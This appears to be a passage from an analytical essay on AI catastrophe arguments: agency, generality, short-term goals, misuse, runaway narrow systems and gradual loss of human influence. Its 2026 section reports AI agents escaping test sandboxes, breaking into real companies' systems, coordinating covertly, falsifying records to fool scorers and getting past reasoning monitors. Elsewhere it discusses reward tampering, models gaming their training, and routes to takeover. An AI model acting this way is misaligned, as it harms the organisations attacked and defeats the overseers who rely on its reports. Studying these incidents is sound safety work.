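Carlsmith gives several reasons to expect that people won't leave agency out. Systems that plan are useful, the most efficient ways of building capable AI may produce them, and planning may emerge unintended once a system is sophisticated enough. A careful developer could address the first two by giving up some profit or choosing a slower method. But if planning emerges by itself, very broad systems may always have it, and removing agency would mean removing much of their breadth.

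The argument depends on some components of agency more than others. A system with autonomy but no goal-directedness is like a computer worm, which can spread beyond anyone's control but doesn't seek power beyond access to more computers. A system with goals but no autonomy is more worrying. Even if a person has to approve every action, a strategically aware AI could present a harmful step as routine. Approval is a serious obstacle only if the approver can check the system's arguments.

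Limiting affordances has the same weakness. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating an AI as harmless because it can act only over the internet, since the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely. They also describe how people might give an AI the goal of preserving itself, either because they would be happy to see AI replace humanity or because they want a more human-like companion. In that case the argument still requires an agent, but it doesn't need instrumental convergence to explain where the goal comes from.

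### Taking generality away

A specialist system with the same goals and autonomy would not satisfy Ngo's premise about superior intelligence, but it might still meet Carlsmith's conditions, because he requires superhuman skill only at some set of powerful tasks.

Kaj Sotala, who studies AI risk, argued in 2018 that catastrophe could come by any of several routes, some of which don't require a superintelligence. In his view, an AI might need only one crucial capability, such as hacking or social manipulation, if that capability was strong enough to overcome human resistance. Such a capability could appear at any point between narrow AI and full superintelligence.

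It is easy to imagine an AI that is superhuman at hacking but has no other abilities. Suppose its model of the world contains only machines and the connections between them. It could take over a large share of the world's computers and might do a trillion dollars of damage. But it wouldn't know that people own the machines, notice strange behaviour and pull out plugs, so it couldn't prepare for any of this. It would probably lose what it had gained as soon as people organised themselves.

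Persuasion is harder to treat as a narrow skill, because to persuade a general, a banker and a lonely teenager, an AI has to know what each of them cares about. But persuasion also makes other skills less necessary, since a system that can persuade almost anyone can find people to do the hacking. Bengio and colleagues imagine a rogue AI that makes up for its lack of robots by influencing leaders and paying people or companies to carry out tasks. Strategy requires even broader knowledge and makes other skills even less necessary, because a strategist has to understand nearly everyone else's work but can leave nearly all of it to them.

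Human rulers suggest that gaining and holding power may take few skills. A dictator may be unable to code or read a balance sheet, but he knows who commands the army and what those people fear. This knowledge is close to what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness. The argument therefore seems to require a system with a broad understanding of how people and institutions work and one or two powerful skills, even if it is very bad at cooking, music and organic chemistry.

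This does make the argument less demanding, but the practical difference may be smaller than it seems. Keeping power raises unfamiliar problems, from electricity supply to public opinion, and a system that couldn't learn new tasks would need loyal helpers for each one. More importantly, developers have no obvious way to produce strategic awareness by itself. Language models learned about politics from the same text as cooking and chemistry, and in systems built this way, strategic awareness and generality tend to develop together. A system trained only on proteins or road traffic would have neither, which is why Carlsmith and Bengio's group both include specialisation among the safeguards they discuss.

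Bengio and colleagues hold that this kind of danger needs all three of their pillars, but they make an exception for narrow systems that collude. Suppose one system breaks into computers, another trades shares and a third writes persuasive letters. None of them could take power alone, but together they would have access, money and influence.

Colluding systems still need breadth, but they can have it as a group even if each one lacks it, so a regulator who checked them one by one could approve them all. Besides a mixture of skills, collusion would require the hacking system to understand what the trading system needed it to do and to have some reason to help. A specialist with no language and no understanding of other agents could hardly do either, so the systems most able to collude would already be less narrow than their specialties suggest.

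### Whether short tasks keep goals short

Keeping an AI's goals small also weakens its agency, without reducing its autonomy or breadth. In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that AI's advantage will lie mainly in short, well-scoped tasks, because nobody can predict a chaotic world far ahead and extra intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns in long-term planning. They pointed out that chief executives, whose job is largely long-term planning, don't have the highest IQs. If Barak and Edelman are right, an AI that made its own long-term plans would have no decisive edge over people who used AI for short tasks.

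Barak described how this could work in a software company. Managers might aim for profit a decade from now, but they would give each AI a measurable target, such as making a website load faster. One AI would write the code and another would check it for faults, and neither would have goals for the company's future.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with much of this. He thought a deliberate focus on limited tasks could postpone the point at which misaligned AI becomes fatal. He found the evidence about chief executives less convincing, because they are still unusually clever on average and their performance also depends on experience. His main disagreement was about whether training an AI on short tasks would keep its goals short-term.

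Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and scores the code by how well the website does in the hour after launch. Some versions of the AI will learn to write good code, but others may learn to fake user reports or delete error logs, which scores just as well. A month later the company discovers the tampering, marks those cases as bad and trains the AI on them. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn only to avoid tampering that someone would notice a month later. In the second case its goal depends on what happens that far ahead, although the company only wanted help with the first hour.

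The effect can also come from selection alone. If 95 of 100 versions of an AI care only about the current hour and five care about the distant future, the 95 will take every chance to cheat, and the company will catch and discard them. The five will behave well while anyone can still punish them. In 2022, Christiano guessed there was about a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept building AI in roughly the same way.

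Christiano also described a danger that doesn't require tampering. An AI with a long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, because developers would change its goal if it scored poorly. Many different long-term goals would therefore lead to good scores, while the only short-term goal that reliably does so is scoring well. He put the chance that this becomes a serious problem and resists simple fixes at about 25%.

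Barak replied that companies could stop training an AI once they had deployed it, so that it would have no stake in how its code was received, and that separate AIs could check each other's work. Christiano liked the idea of checks but doubted how much they would help. He compared the managers to people with no knowledge of software who have to oversee senior engineers, each of whom cares only about looking good today. Others disagreed about whether companies would notice problems in time. An employer usually bears the losses from a dishonest employee's mistakes and so has a strong reason to investigate, but a quick fix that hides the symptoms is cheaper than finding the cause.

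Christiano's reply is strong because it doesn't depend on AI being better than people at long-term planning, which is what Barak and Edelman mostly dispute. An AI that is mediocre at planning a decade ahead could still use excellent short-term skills to prevent anyone from correcting it. But his percentages are guesses, and he thought AI probably would not take over the world, putting the overall risk at 10 to 20%.

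### What AI agents did in 2026

Until July 2026, these debates rested almost entirely on imagined cases. That month, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got out of a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking a difficult cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards. They were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages.

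METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' motives. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents made contact with one another and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. They left more than 70,000 messages and files on a single message board in under a week.

The agents' goal was modest. OpenAI traces the incident mainly to cheating on the test. Cotra found that the agents had already worked out how to get the answer to any task, but believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had got it in the intended way. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the scorer. The scorer OpenAI used made no such check, so the effort did not improve their scores. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*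 (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward says that the agent had not gone rogue and had basically cheated to do what it was asked.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic at first thought this was closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September, after finding a fourth incident and studying the first three more closely, it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. When researchers reran the episode involving Claude Mythos 5, which had behaved worst, the model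 stopped only when given unambiguous proof that the internet was real. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, and no coordination between agents.

Some unauthorised actions had nothing to do with power. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip gave the model no advantage. The UK AI Security Institute also caught Claude Mythos 5 acting without authorisation on the live internet during a test, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

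The security incidents are the best evidence so far for instrumental convergence in real systems. An agent that only had to pass a test collected passwords, and Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to buy a phone number it needed to open an account. OpenAI reports that some of its agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access and information that might be useful to the group. Cotra found that a few even risked failing their own tests to help the others. None of these agents needed a large-scale goal to do this. They were quick and skilled, so getting extra access took them little effort, and many had no honest way to finish their tasks. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had solved.

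The evidence for large-scale goals is much weaker. The agents' aims did spread from their own tests to the group's, which is a step toward such goals, but the group was still trying to beat the scorer. Cotra nevertheless thinks the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover beginning inside an AI company. In August 2026 she expected that within six months the leading agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside such a company. That operation could then bring in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. Her forecast assumes that the agents' ambition will increase by as much as it did last time, and that they will target human investigators instead of automated scorers. The agents had already begun to falsify records of their own actions, though only to fool the scorer.

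The evidence for Carlsmith's difficulty premise is mixed. In Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI found that its model was over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure when it ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. Developers can clearly make such behaviour rarer, but Carlsmith's premise concerns systems that never seek power in unintended ways on any input they meet, and these reductions fall short of that standard. Some agents refused to take part, so systems built from the same model can behave quite differently.

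The incidents offer much less support for the damage and disempowerment premises. The cost was far below a trillion dollars, and OpenAI's staff stopped the agents once they understood what was happening. However, one team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and OpenAI didn't connect the activity to Hugging Face until 20 July.

The incidents also don't settle how much breadth the argument needs, because all the agents ran on general-purpose models. The skills that mattered were hacking, persistence and coordination. At OpenAI, some agents searched for flaws, others searched for passwords, and others organised the rest. This resembles the collusion that worries Bengio's group, except that these were broad systems that had specialised for a few days. They could cooperate easily because they shared a language and were mostly copies of the same model, unlike narrow systems built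 for different jobs.

The incidents bear most directly on the dispute between Barak and Christiano. Agents with short, well-scoped tasks used their short-term skills to tamper with how people measured their work. Christiano's story begins the same way, and the company in it then trains the behaviour away. OpenAI is now expanding the training that rewards models for how they complete a task as well as whether they complete it. Anthropic's tests of new monitors that read a model's reasoning give a reason to be careful about what such training teaches. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because they too accepted the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation.

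## What misuse and runaway narrow systems require

In misuse, a person supplies the dangerous goal, so the argument doesn't have to explain how an AI comes to have one, as an argument from power-seeking does. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, traces a path to disaster for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in which a model has a dangerous skill, somebody uses it to make and release a weapon, and many people die. Chin classes the risk as intentional and lists humans, not AI, as the actor.

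In the simplest kind of misuse, the person supplies both the goal and the plan, and the AI only has to be good at something dangerous. It doesn't need preferences of its own, it can wait for instructions at every step, and it can be useless outside its field. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert who wanted a new biological weapon would need a model with strong biological skills, but not a general one.

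### A drug-discovery model with the opposite aim

Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues described the best-known demonstration in their 2022 paper *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. Their company used a model to propose new medicines and normally steered it away from toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats, they steered it toward toxic ones instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that their software predicted to be highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX, and others were new.

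This is the molecule-proposing system from the first section, which has almost no generality or agency. The researchers didn't add any and changed only what they asked it for.

The experiment is weaker evidence about what a malicious user could achieve. The toxicity figures were predictions, and the researchers made none of the molecules. A person with a list of 40,000 designs would still have to choose one, make it without being fatally poisoned, and deliver it. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with trained chemists and plenty of money, was not short of toxic molecules to choose from, but when it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, it killed over a dozen people, far fewer than a skilled attack could have.

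Biologists now have many specialised models too. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes them as smaller than the leading language models because they train mostly on biological data. Developers typically release the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, share and modify them. Nobody can monitor what people do with a model on their own computers the way a company can monitor what they type into its chatbot.

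The user still has to turn a design into something physical, and other people can check that step. For example, companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences. AI can redesign a protein to make it harder for this software to recognise. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) found that recently updated screening tools coped well with such redesigns, but concluded that other kinds of screening were urgently needed. A check like this works because the model can't place an order itself.

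### What breadth and agency add

Most people who might want to cause a catastrophe aren't experts. An AI system's breadth matters a lot to them, because a long project can fail at any step. Suppose forging banknotes takes ten steps, from finding the paper to spending the notes, and a forger has to succeed at all of them. A beginner has a 50% chance at each step. An expert has a 95% chance at nine steps but 50% at the other, making the hologram. The table compares a specialist tool, which makes success at the hologram step certain, with a general assistant, which gives its user an 80% chance at any step.

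| | No help | Specialist tool | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Expert | 32% | 63% | 50% |

The specialist tool helps the expert most because it fixes the expert's only weakness. It barely helps the beginner, who could still fail at nine other steps, whereas the general assistant raises the beginner's chances of success about a hundredfold. Real forgers can retry a failed step, so everyone's actual odds would be better, but the pattern would be similar.

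A model's breadth of knowledge helps only if its advice is right. A 2025 experiment found that language models did little to help beginners with biological laboratory work. One common explanation was that such work depends on tacit knowledge, or know-how gained only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found another reason. The models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on beginners' lack of laboratory experience. If they are right, the 2025 result was due more to the limits of that year's models than to the limits of what beginners can do with good advice.

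A general model might also supply a narrow skill that developers have tried to withhold. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) tests whether coding agents can recreate published biological tools from limited information, since agents that could do so might defeat restrictions on access.

Agency reduces the labour that misuse requires. A fraudster can use a question-answering system to write a convincing letter to each of a thousand victims, but he has to send the letters, read the replies and keep track of what each victim believes. An agent could also do those tasks.

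Agency in an AI system reduces a criminal's need for accomplices, who can refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. If each accomplice independently has a 5% chance of informing, a plot with 20 of them has about a 36% chance of staying secret, and one with two has about a 90% chance. Large criminal projects have always depended on many people agreeing to take part, and this has probably prevented some of them. An agent that does the work of 18 accomplices removes most of that protection, even if it is no more skilled than they were.

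So misuse requires neither breadth nor agency, but each increases the number of people who could attempt it, because a broad system can supply skills they lack and an agentic one can do work for which they would otherwise need staff.

### Hacking a network from a one-line goal

In late 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how much of a cyberattack an AI can carry out on its own. It built Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company that does sensitive research. Earlier simulations included a weak route for models to find, but AISI didn't deliberately put one in Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

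Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior the institute had not seen in its simulations before.

Here the person supplies only a goal, which someone who knew nothing about networks could write in a sentence, and the model makes the plan. OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical, its highest level, if the model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. A model also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The institute thinks its results support a Critical rating for both models.

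The test also left out much of what a real attacker faces. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that no security staff were watching, so the result provides little evidence about whether the models could avoid detection or hold on to what they had taken. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they still had no passwords. The institute had also switched off the safeguards that limit help with hacking in the public product. However, the institute regards the result as a minimum, and the simulated company had no cloud services or real users, which gave an attacker fewer ways in.

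The models did this narrow task with broad skills, such as forming hypotheses and building tools, which a classic worm lacks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute has also noticed skill in cyberattacks increasingly appearing as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy, without explicit training. A purely narrow hacking system may be possible, but nobody needs to build one to get a system that hacks very well. For the same reason, a developer can't easily leave hacking out of a model that is good at programming, and so has to control who uses the model and for what.

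OpenAI does this partly by giving a version with fewer refusals only to security professionals it has approved. Chin's catalogue of remedies fits this approach. For intentional harm, it lists checks on customers' identities, detection of malicious use and protection of models against theft. It places the development of non-agentic AI under risks in which the AI itself acts. Removing an AI's agency would still reduce misuse by making attacks slower and more laborious, but attackers could still get good advice from it.

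### A dangerous theorem

Another 2026 result, which involved no attack, was mathematical work on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. The Record reported that an internal Claude model had produced it. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about these grids, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given location, seem to be very hard even for quantum computers. Cryptographers have built new encryption on these problems because a large quantum computer could break much of the encryption now in use.

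The main result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems about structured lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption more efficient. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, explains that the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial. In the simplest case, the number of steps grows roughly like *n* raised to the power log *n*, where *n* measures the size of each structured component. For example, if an attack took exactly *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would increase the number of steps from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹. If the attack took 2ⁿ steps instead, the same change would increase the number from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹².

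The real attack has much larger constants than this toy version. Against the smallest versions of the two US standards built on structured lattices, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, and older attacks need fewer. Those standards also get stronger by adding components while *n* stays at 256, so the result doesn't apply to them directly. But the group expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will make it practical.

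If an AI finds a dangerous quantum algorithm, the algorithm will be just as dangerous as if a human mathematician had found it. Finding it may require an AI that can try out ideas for days, but anyone with a copy and a powerful quantum computer could use it. Limits on an AI's agency do very little here, because an AI that needed approval for every action and could only output text could still write the algorithm down.

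The other news that week shows how people handle dangerous knowledge instead. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods on which internet security partly depends. These flaws have nothing to do with the lattice work, and the companies say they pose no immediate threat to the public. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027.

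CIRG, by contrast, wants AI companies to share what they find, including which systems resisted attack. Which policy makes sense depends on how close a weakness is to practical use. Secrecy gives defenders time to replace a broken system, but the companies point out that other laboratories are doing research too, and any of them could find the same mathematical weakness. Publishing helps experts judge which replacement to trust.

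### Programs that nobody was steering

Misuse requires a person who wants to cause harm. Some narrow systems have caused harm that nobody wanted, or far more harm than anyone wanted, because they acted faster or more widely than people could follow. These systems had a great deal of autonomy but very little breadth and hardly any ability to adapt.

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm onto the internet. It guessed passwords and exploited flaws in a few common programs, and it reached perhaps 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those then connected. Morris did not design it to destroy anything. Each copy checked whether another was already running on the same computer, but one time in seven it stayed anyway, so that administrators couldn't keep it out by faking a reply. This happened so often that copies piled up until the computers could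 do nothing else. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and sent out repairs within a couple of days. Many sites had cut themselves off from the network, which protected them but also kept the repairs from reaching them.

NotPetya was much worse, partly because its creators did want to do damage. In June 2017 it spread through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then moved through company networks using a flaw in Windows and passwords it collected along the way. It looked like ransomware, but paying didn't bring the files back. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military.

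The attackers seem to have been aiming at Ukraine, but their program could not tell Ukrainian targets from others, and it hit companies around the world that had offices or partners there. Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that a White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The drug company Merck lost about $870 million, FedEx's European subsidiary about $400 million, and the shipping company Maersk up to $300 million.

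NotPetya's own design largely stopped its spread. It looked for new targets mainly inside networks it had already entered, and it locked each computer within about an hour, after which that computer could no longer spread it. Separating networks and installing Microsoft's patch, available since March, also limited the damage, although NotPetya used stolen passwords to get into some patched computers.

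Trading programs caused a different sort of accident on 6 May 2010. According to a report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, an investment company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed the American share market. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other companies' fast trading programs bought some of these contracts, then traded them back and forth among themselves.

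This was a problem because the selling program measured only volume. If traders exchange 20,000 contracts in a minute, it sells 1,800. If fast programs then pass the same contracts around until the volume reaches 60,000, it sells 5,400, although no new buyers have arrived. In one 14-second period, fast traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones index fell about 600 points in five minutes, on top of earlier losses.

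An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stopped falling, and the index regained most of the drop within about 20 minutes. Exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Critics, including the exchange, disputed how much blame the selling program deserved, and in 2016 a London trader pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that day. Whichever account is right, the programs did roughly what their owners had told them to. Chin, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, describes accidents like this, in which parts that work as intended interact badly because they are closely connected.

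The last example, Waymo's driverless cars, is also the most adaptable of these systems. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. A car that handles ordinary traffic extremely well misread a situation that most human drivers would have understood from the flashing lights.

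Fortune reported that month that the cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It also cited Waymo's own finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A human driver's mistake usually stays with that driver, but cars running the same software may all repeat the same mistake. Because one company controlled the whole fleet, it could easily contain the problem by taking all of its cars off the freeways with one decision, which Morris could not do with his worm.

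### Costly or lasting

None of these events came close to a permanent catastrophe. A worm can't adapt when somebody repairs the flaw it depends on, and the selling program couldn't respond to falling prices, but people can try something new each time and tend to learn from the last failure. The damage was also to things people can restore, such as data, prices and traffic. NotPetya was one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history, yet the companies it hit were mostly working normally again within weeks or months. On this evidence, a narrow system that can't adapt will cause a damaging accident and then be stopped, unless other systems or people adapt on its behalf.

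Some of this evidence reflects good luck, though. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days, but only because one copy of a crucial database had survived in an office in Ghana that a power cut had disconnected before the attack. Repairs can also fail to prevent the next accident. After 2010, American regulators introduced automatic trading pauses for individual shares, but in August 2015 the prices of many investment funds still diverged from the value of their holdings.

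A system doesn't have to outlast human resistance if it can do something irreversible before the resistance starts. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and reported it to his superiors as a malfunction. If engineers had connected the satellites directly to the Soviet missiles, that one error could have started a nuclear war, even though the system was narrow and could not plan.

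Smallpox is a harder case for the view that adaptation is essential. The virus had no intelligence and changed slowly, yet it killed about 300 million people in the 20th century before vaccination eradicated it. People could eventually stop it, as they could stop a worm, because it couldn't evade the vaccine. But vaccinating the world took far longer than repairing a few thousand computers, and the deaths were irreversible. A misused biological model could therefore contribute to a lasting catastrophe even if neither the model nor the virus pursued a goal.

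A narrow system that can't adapt seems able to cause a lasting catastrophe only if the damage it does can't be repaired and happens faster than people can intervene. Damage from most software meets neither condition, but damage from weapons and pathogens may meet both, so what an operator connects a narrow system to matters more than how intelligent the system is.

The ability to adapt would remove a worm's main weakness but also make it a different kind of system. A program that could invent new attacks, as the Astra models did in Zero Energy, would need much of their breadth and, at least for now, far more computing power than most of the machines it broke into could provide. The Morris worm could run on almost any computer it reached because it was so small.

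## What gradual loss of human influence requires

Several writers worry about a loss of human influence that, unlike a worm or a market crash, nobody would clearly notice, because each step towards it would look like an improvement. Ngo lists three ways AIs could come to have power over people: they could seek it as a means to other goals, they could want it for its own sake, or people could hand it to them. The argument from power-seeking covers the first two, but the third doesn't require AIs to want anything.

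In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Christiano described how a handover might begin. An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things that AI could do for them. After ten such designs have worked, few people will study the eleventh argument closely. The AI in this example needs great skill in physics but hardly any agency, because it only answers questions.

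### Getting what we measure

*What failure looks like*, which Christiano published in 2019, begins with the difference between goals that can be pursued by trial and error and goals that require understanding. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep the ones that work. If she wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, she has no quick result to learn from and has to understand the question herself. Machine learning widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal, because a computer can try a vast number of strategies when it can score the results.

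Institutions already favour goals they can measure, and Christiano expects AI to strengthen this habit until the measurements no longer track what people wanted from them. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and victims report 600 of them. Better street lighting prevents 100 burglaries, which brings reports down to 540. A reporting form that takes an hour to fill in prevents none, but if only 450 victims finish it, the form looks two and a half times as effective as the lighting. A police chief would easily spot the problem with the form, but she would have more trouble spotting it in the hundredth small change that an AI had found by trial and error.

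For a while people can spot such failures and choose better measures. But as the systems become more complicated, Christiano argues, people will need AI to find the failures too, and they will have to judge that AI by something measurable. Eventually millions of systems, each pursuing a simple goal, will resist any large reform. A country that holds back its AI will fall behind others economically and militarily. People really will get richer for a time, so there may be no moment when most of them agree that things have gone wrong. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and he also describes a "bang", in which AIs that seek influence suddenly stop cooperating.

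### Ngo's reading and Christiano's reply

In early 2021 Ngo published an essay on dangers that don't depend on AIs being autonomous agents with general abilities, and he included Christiano's "whimper" scenario among them. He thought the scenario was about narrow, non-agentic systems that competition forces companies and governments to use, and he found that version implausible.

Ngo's main objection to Christiano's story was that its systems do things no narrow system could do. Christiano described corporations that end up relying on extortion and theft, and law enforcement that hides its own failures. Ngo asked how anyone would train a narrow system to get away with extortion, when the sign of failure is an arrest months later. He argued that a police AI that kept clever researchers from discovering the true crime rate would need a plan and reasoning roughly as broad as a human's. That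 would make it a misaligned general agent, which people were already worried about. Developers could also train such a general system to pursue vaguer and better goals than a crime statistic, much as people can follow vague instructions.

He also doubted the competitive pressure. The biggest technology companies had enormous cash reserves, and governments already regulated finance and health care to prevent much smaller harms. He thought innovation, which is hard to measure, drove the economy more than measurable targets did. Millions of systems with different simple goals would probably cancel each other out. Officials might understand an automated economy better than the present one, because they could track much more of it.

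Christiano replied that he hadn't intended any such distinction. "I don't think I said anything about narrowness or agency," he wrote, and he thought that whether a system optimises for something easily measured was "mostly orthogonal to these other axes". The systems in his story did understand the world in detail. It was the humans who used trial and error, because people who don't know how a system works can only choose between systems by their results.

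Christiano's argument also does not require competition to intensify. Organisations with measurable goals pursue them more effectively, so they gain control of more and more resources. For example, if such organisations start with 1% of an economy and grow by 20% a year while the rest grows by 5%, they will have more than half of it after 35 years, even if nobody else changes how they work. Christiano agreed with Ngo that people might benefit enormously from AI, but his claim was about relative influence. Human reasoning is currently almost the only thing that steers the future. Once other reasoning does so too, people could be much richer and still have less say in what happens.

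Ngo added a note to his essay saying that he had apparently misread Christiano and no longer fully endorsed the section, which he left up for reference. He wasn't the only one to misread Christiano. A commenter on a summary of the debate on the forum LessWrong had to point out that the AIs in the whimper story are neither narrow nor lacking in agency.

Ngo and Christiano still disagreed about what an AI trained on short tasks would try to do on long ones. Ngo thought an AI would not carry over the goal of reducing reported crime from ten-minute tasks to year-long ones, because the tasks have too little in common. He thought it would more likely learn a general motive to follow instructions, which has no special bias towards measurable goals. Christiano thought it could just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. The two motives lead to much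 the same behaviour in training, except that the second scores better whenever the AI can fool the rater.

Ngo expected people to catch such an AI after its release, when thousands of researchers might study its effects for years using methods it had not encountered in training. Christiano expected a smaller gap between training and later evaluation, because developers would work to close it. He told pessimists that the chance of getting AIs to generalise well, if people really try, was at least 25% or 50%, and he told optimists that it was at most 50% or 75%.

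### News feeds, toasters and A/B tests

Christiano conceded that if one calls everything that steers the future "agentic", then his story is about agents, and non-agentic reasoning isn't worrying. So a lot depends on what counts as steering. Ngo proposed Facebook's news feed as a test case, which he thought steers the world weakly towards political polarisation without being an agent.

Christiano didn't think the feed steers in any meaningful sense. It relies on short-term events that happen to lead to polarisation, and he compared it to a toaster "steering" the world towards more toast. Neither machine gains the relevant kind of control as it improves. An engineer can make a toaster better at toasting without giving it more control over how much toast the world contains. If the feed chose posts because they would polarise people in the long run, Christiano would call that steering, and he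 assumed Ngo would call the feed an agent.

The comparison makes the feed look a little safer than it is. If polarised users come back more often, engineers who start optimising the feed for visits over a whole year may push people towards polarisation without meaning to, a risk that toaster designers don't face.

A/B testing comes closer to steering. A website shows half its visitors a green button and the other half a blue one, then keeps the colour that sells more. The program that runs the test needn't plan anything or know why people buy. But if a company tested thousands of changes on more people and over longer periods, it would move the world towards whatever it was measuring, and further testing would move the world further. Christiano thought this was much more like steering, but accepted that such methods can steer the very distant future only if they somehow generalise beyond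 the periods tested.

Steering in Christiano's sense involves goal-directedness. But the goal can belong to a whole arrangement of managers, testers and programs, just as the shop owner's profit goal was in her script and not in the machine that answered the script's questions. The arrangement may not need much autonomy, since a manager could approve every new button. An inspector who examined each program separately could correctly conclude that none was an agent and still miss that the arrangement as a whole was steering.

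### What Ngo still feared from narrow systems

Ngo ended his essay with four questions about narrow, non-agentic AI. He asked what makes global totalitarianism more likely, what makes war between great powers more likely, what makes misuse more likely or more harmful, and how AIs that matter morally might come to harm.

Totalitarianism worried him because dictators depend on other people to keep control, and they need fewer people as machines do more of that work. In the extreme case, a single immortal dictator could rule the world with no realistic chance of being overthrown. Narrow AI might also help a would-be dictator gain power through manipulation. Large numbers of people can give detailed feedback on what persuades them, and the data stay useful because human psychology changes slowly.

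Ngo's concerns about war were weapons that favour the attacker and doubts about whether a country's nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A program that only locates submarines could create such doubts without having any goals. He also worried that AIs capable of suffering might be exploited by companies on the scale of factory farming. Whether a system can suffer is separate from how general or agentic it is. He was less worried about addictive AI, which he expected to be a large public health problem but not a catastrophe.

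### Gradual disempowerment

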